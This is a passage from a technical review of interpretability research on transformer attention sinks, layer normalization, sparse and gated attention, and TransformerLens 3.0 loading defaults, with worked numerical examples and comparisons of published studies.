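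The study used several of the conventions without trouble. Folding did no harm, and mean ablation worked because the neurons' activity varies with the text. To show that induction heads drive neuron 2378, the team forced those heads to attend only to the first token, on the assumption that a head attending to the attention sink is effectively off. The neuron's activation fell substantially. Of the conventions, only treating the scale as a constant would have hidden the mechanism.

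GPT-2 without layer normalization provides a second test. In the original GPT-2 Medium, replacing any of the top three entropy neurons with its average activation raised the loss. In the version without normalization, replacing the same neurons had no effect. Further training alone had already weakened them considerably, for unclear reasons, so removing normalization explains only the last part of the decline. The changed model was also overconfident. The average entropy of its predictions fell from 2.86 to 2.53, and the researchers think the loss of these neurons cannot be the only cause.

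This partly resolves Nanda's doubt about whether the scale does useful computation. In GPT-2, the scale helps set the model's confidence, which affects loss and calibration but barely affects which of two names the model rates as more likely.

### Sparse attention after training

The other comparisons change attention instead of normalization. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, gave each pair of tokens in each head a gate that is either open or closed:

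$$h_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} G_{ij}\, A_{ij}\, v_j, \qquad P(G_{ij} = 1) = \text{sigmoid}(q_i \cdot k_j)$$

Training then minimized the expected number of open gates while keeping the loss close to the original. For GPT-2 Small, the target loss was 3.50, compared with 3.48 originally. The gates come after softmax, so the remaining weights no longer have to sum to one, and a head can add nothing by closing all its gates. After training, GPT-2 kept 0.22% of its attention connections and OLMo-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, kept 0.44%. On average, a GPT-2 head makes far less than one connection per token.

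The attention sink mostly disappeared in the sparse version of GPT-2. Its heads attended to the BOS token mainly in the first three layers and hardly at all from layer 5 onwards. In the ordinary GPT-2, the share of attention on BOS rose after the early layers and stayed high.

However, the first token could still act as a threshold. In the background example, closing the gate on the first token would leave the other ten weights at 0.0024 each, because softmax has already divided by a total that includes the first token. The head would read nothing from the first token, but that token's score would still keep the other weights low. The penalty discourages this, since the same score that raises a token's attention weight also tends to open its gate, but it does not rule it out. Comparing the softmax weights before and after gating would show whether it happens.

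Circuits also became much smaller. Draye and colleagues ranked components by patching and kept the top ones until they accounted for 90% of the model's preference for the right answer. Across their tasks, which included IOI, greater-than and docstrings, the sparse models needed between 1.4 and 4.5 times fewer heads and between 5.4 and 97 times fewer connections. To copy a letter from a repeated string, GPT-2 needed 61 heads before it was made sparse and 9 after. The team also traced how latents in GPT-2 affect one another, and needed 3.4 times fewer heads to explain 90% of such an effect in the sparse model.

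These gains can't be attributed to the missing sink, because the penalty removed nearly every other connection too. GPT-2 was also trained for a further 1.2 million steps on 64-token texts, then compared with the original model. A version that could attend to BOS without penalty would show how much the sink matters.

The sparse circuits also may not describe the original model. For the IOI and greater-than tasks, the most important heads in the two versions of GPT-2 overlapped by only 40% to 50%. Draye and colleagues expected this because they wanted the model to reorganise its computation.

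The ablation method also varied, because the paper reports whichever of zero and mean ablation gave the smaller circuit for each model. The choice probably matters less in the sparse model. A head that usually outputs exactly zero has a mean output close to zero, so both methods replace its output with nearly the same value. In the original GPT-2, the mean can include a constant copied from the first token.

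### A sink inside the circuit

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models at OpenAI from scratch on Python code, with most of the weights fixed at zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. The models' circuits for 20 simple coding tasks were about 16 times smaller than those of ordinary models with the same loss.

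Some of these models have a learned sink. Each head has its own number $b$, which appears in the softmax denominator but belongs to no token:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{e^{b} + \sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}}$$

With $b = 6$ and ten tokens that score 0, each token receives 0.0024 of the attention, as in the background example. The remaining 0.976 goes to no token, so the head doesn't need a token with a high score and a short value vector. Gao and colleagues report that learned sinks made attention circuits cleaner with little effect on the loss.

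One of their circuits, which determines whether a list should end with one closing bracket or two, shows how including the sink helps explain what a head does. A head in layer 2 averages a signal for opening brackets over the whole text, which gives a rough measure of how deeply the list is nested. A head in layer 4 uses that measure as its query. In a flat list, this second head's attention scores stay well below the sink's, so it adds almost nothing. In a nested list, its scores rise well above the sink's, and it writes a signal for two closing brackets.

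The sink therefore acts as the threshold that turns a gradual measure into a yes-or-no decision. Published accounts of heads such as 10.7 in GPT-2 don't describe this role. Knowing it allowed the team to predict mistakes. Suppose the threshold corresponds to an average of 0.15. A nested list with two opening brackets in 10 tokens averages 0.2, which is above the threshold, but the same two brackets in 40 tokens average 0.05, which is below it. As the team predicted, the sparse model wrongly closed long nested lists with a single bracket, and ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. Unmatched opening brackets in a comment before a flat list caused the opposite error in the sparse model, which closed the list with two brackets.

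A circuit can be clear without a learned sink, though. The team's simplest example, a circuit that closes a string with the matching quotation mark, comes from a model without one. The models differ from ordinary ones in many other ways. At most points in the network they keep only a quarter of their activations, and they have very narrow heads, usually lack position embeddings, and use a separate table for common word pairs. They use RMSNorm, partly because folding its gain into the weights keeps every zero weight at zero. Folding in the centering from ordinary layer normalization would add a constant to each row of a weight matrix and fill in the zeros.

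Gao and colleagues tested their circuits with mean ablation, but they averaged over the whole training distribution instead of matched prompts. This makes their test stricter than the one in the IOI study, because it cancels only what is constant across all Python code, not everything that two versions of one sentence share. In one of their example tasks, both prompts of a pair use the same variable name. Patching between the two would miss the components that copy the name, while their test includes them. The learned sink is a parameter, not one of the units they could remove, so it remained in every circuit at full strength.

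They accept that mean ablation is a weaker test than replacing activations with others drawn at random from the training distribution, which was much harder for their circuits to pass. To guard against misleading results, they also removed only the circuit from the model, and performance on the task collapsed.

### Gates and learned sinks in larger models

The clearest evidence about what removes a sink comes from Alibaba's Qwen team. In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained models with 15 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens, varying where they placed gates, which are learned numbers between 0 and 1 that multiply part of the attention computation.

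| Gate | Attention to the first token | Largest activation, averaged over layers | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 1,053 | 6.026 |
| On each coordinate of a head's output | 4.8% | 94 | 5.761 |
| One number for each head's output | 7.3% | 98 | 5.792 |
| On the value vectors | 29.7% | 125 | 5.820 |
| On the head's output, same for every input | 36.4% | 471 | 5.917 |
| On the head's output, limited to between 0.5 and 1 | 45.1% | 892 | 5.900 |

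The gate in the last row has the same position and inputs as the one in the second row, but it can never close by more than half. With this gate, the sink stayed almost as strong as without one. The ability to silence a head, rather than the extra parameters, therefore removes the sink, as the no-op account predicts.

Gating the value vectors also separates massive activations from attention sinks. It cut the largest activations almost as much as gating the output did, but left a substantial sink. Qiu, Wang and colleagues conclude that sinks do not require massive activations. Attention to the first token fell by more than a third in their own results, although they write that gating the value vectors doesn't reduce it.

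All of these gates improved perplexity, including the one that left the sink in place, so the improvement does not depend on removing the first-token sink. The paper does not compare circuits, and whether a gated model is easier to interpret remains an open question.

Gates change what an attention plot leaves out. In an ordinary model, a head that adds almost nothing has a dark first column and faint weights elsewhere. In a gated model, a head can spread its attention over several words while its gate is nearly closed, so the plot looks active even though the head adds almost nothing. The average gate value in the best model was only 0.116. Attention plots of gated models need to show the gate as well, for the same reason that plots of GPT-2 need the first column.

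Recent open models have adopted both solutions. Qwen3-Next uses gating, and the largest activation that Qiu, Huang and colleagues found in it was 38.5. OpenAI's GPT-OSS has learned sinks much like those in the weight-sparse models. Comparisons with older models are uncontrolled, because the models also differ in size, training data and design. With these newer models, there is much less reason to exclude the first token from a sparse autoencoder's training data. Centering still matters, because both have outlier dimensions, such as coordinate 1572 in Qwen3-Next, that can leave many latents dead.

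### TransformerLens 3.0

In April 2026, Larson (2026) announced in *TransformerLens 3.0* a new way of loading models that by default neither folds layer normalization nor centers the weights.

Earlier versions rebuilt every model inside the library, which made new models slow to add, and any difference from the original code could cause bugs. To avoid these problems, the new version wraps the original code from Hugging Face, the site that distributes most open models, and keeps the original weights. Large values were not a reason for the change. The new version launched with support for 48 architectures. The old loading function still folds and centers by default, but Larson intends to remove it in the next major version.

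Researchers can restore the old processing with one command, and TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode* recommends doing so for two kinds of analysis. The first is logit attribution, where it warns that raw weights give wrong results. Suppose a head's output, after division by the scale, is (2, 2), the gain is (0.1, 1), and a token's row in the unembedding is (1, 1). The head adds 0.2 + 2 = 2.2 to the logit, but multiplying its output by the raw unembedding gives 4 because that leaves out the gain. Folding the gain into the unembedding prevents this error, though a researcher can also get the right answer from raw weights by applying the gain separately.

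The second is the analysis of residual stream lengths. For a vector $x$ with $d$ coordinates and mean $\mu$, and with $Px$ as the centered vector,

$$\|x\|^2 = \|Px\|^2 + d\mu^2$$

Layer normalization discards the mean, so only $\|Px\|$ matters to later layers, and dividing it by $\sqrt{d}$ gives the normalization scale. If a GPT-2 vector has 768 coordinates with a mean of 3 and a centered length of 60, its raw length is about 103, so a plot of raw lengths would mostly show the discarded mean. In Llama and other RMSNorm models, the raw length already determines the scale.

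Neither setting hides massive activations in the residual stream, since centering barely changes a value of 3,000. The new default can make outlier dimensions harder to see in the output of a normalization step, because that output then includes the gain, which is tiny for some of these dimensions.

Most circuit results should not depend on the setting. Folding and centering don't change what later layers read, so mean and resample ablation give the same results either way, apart from rounding. Zero ablation results can differ because the old processing moves the value biases out of the heads.
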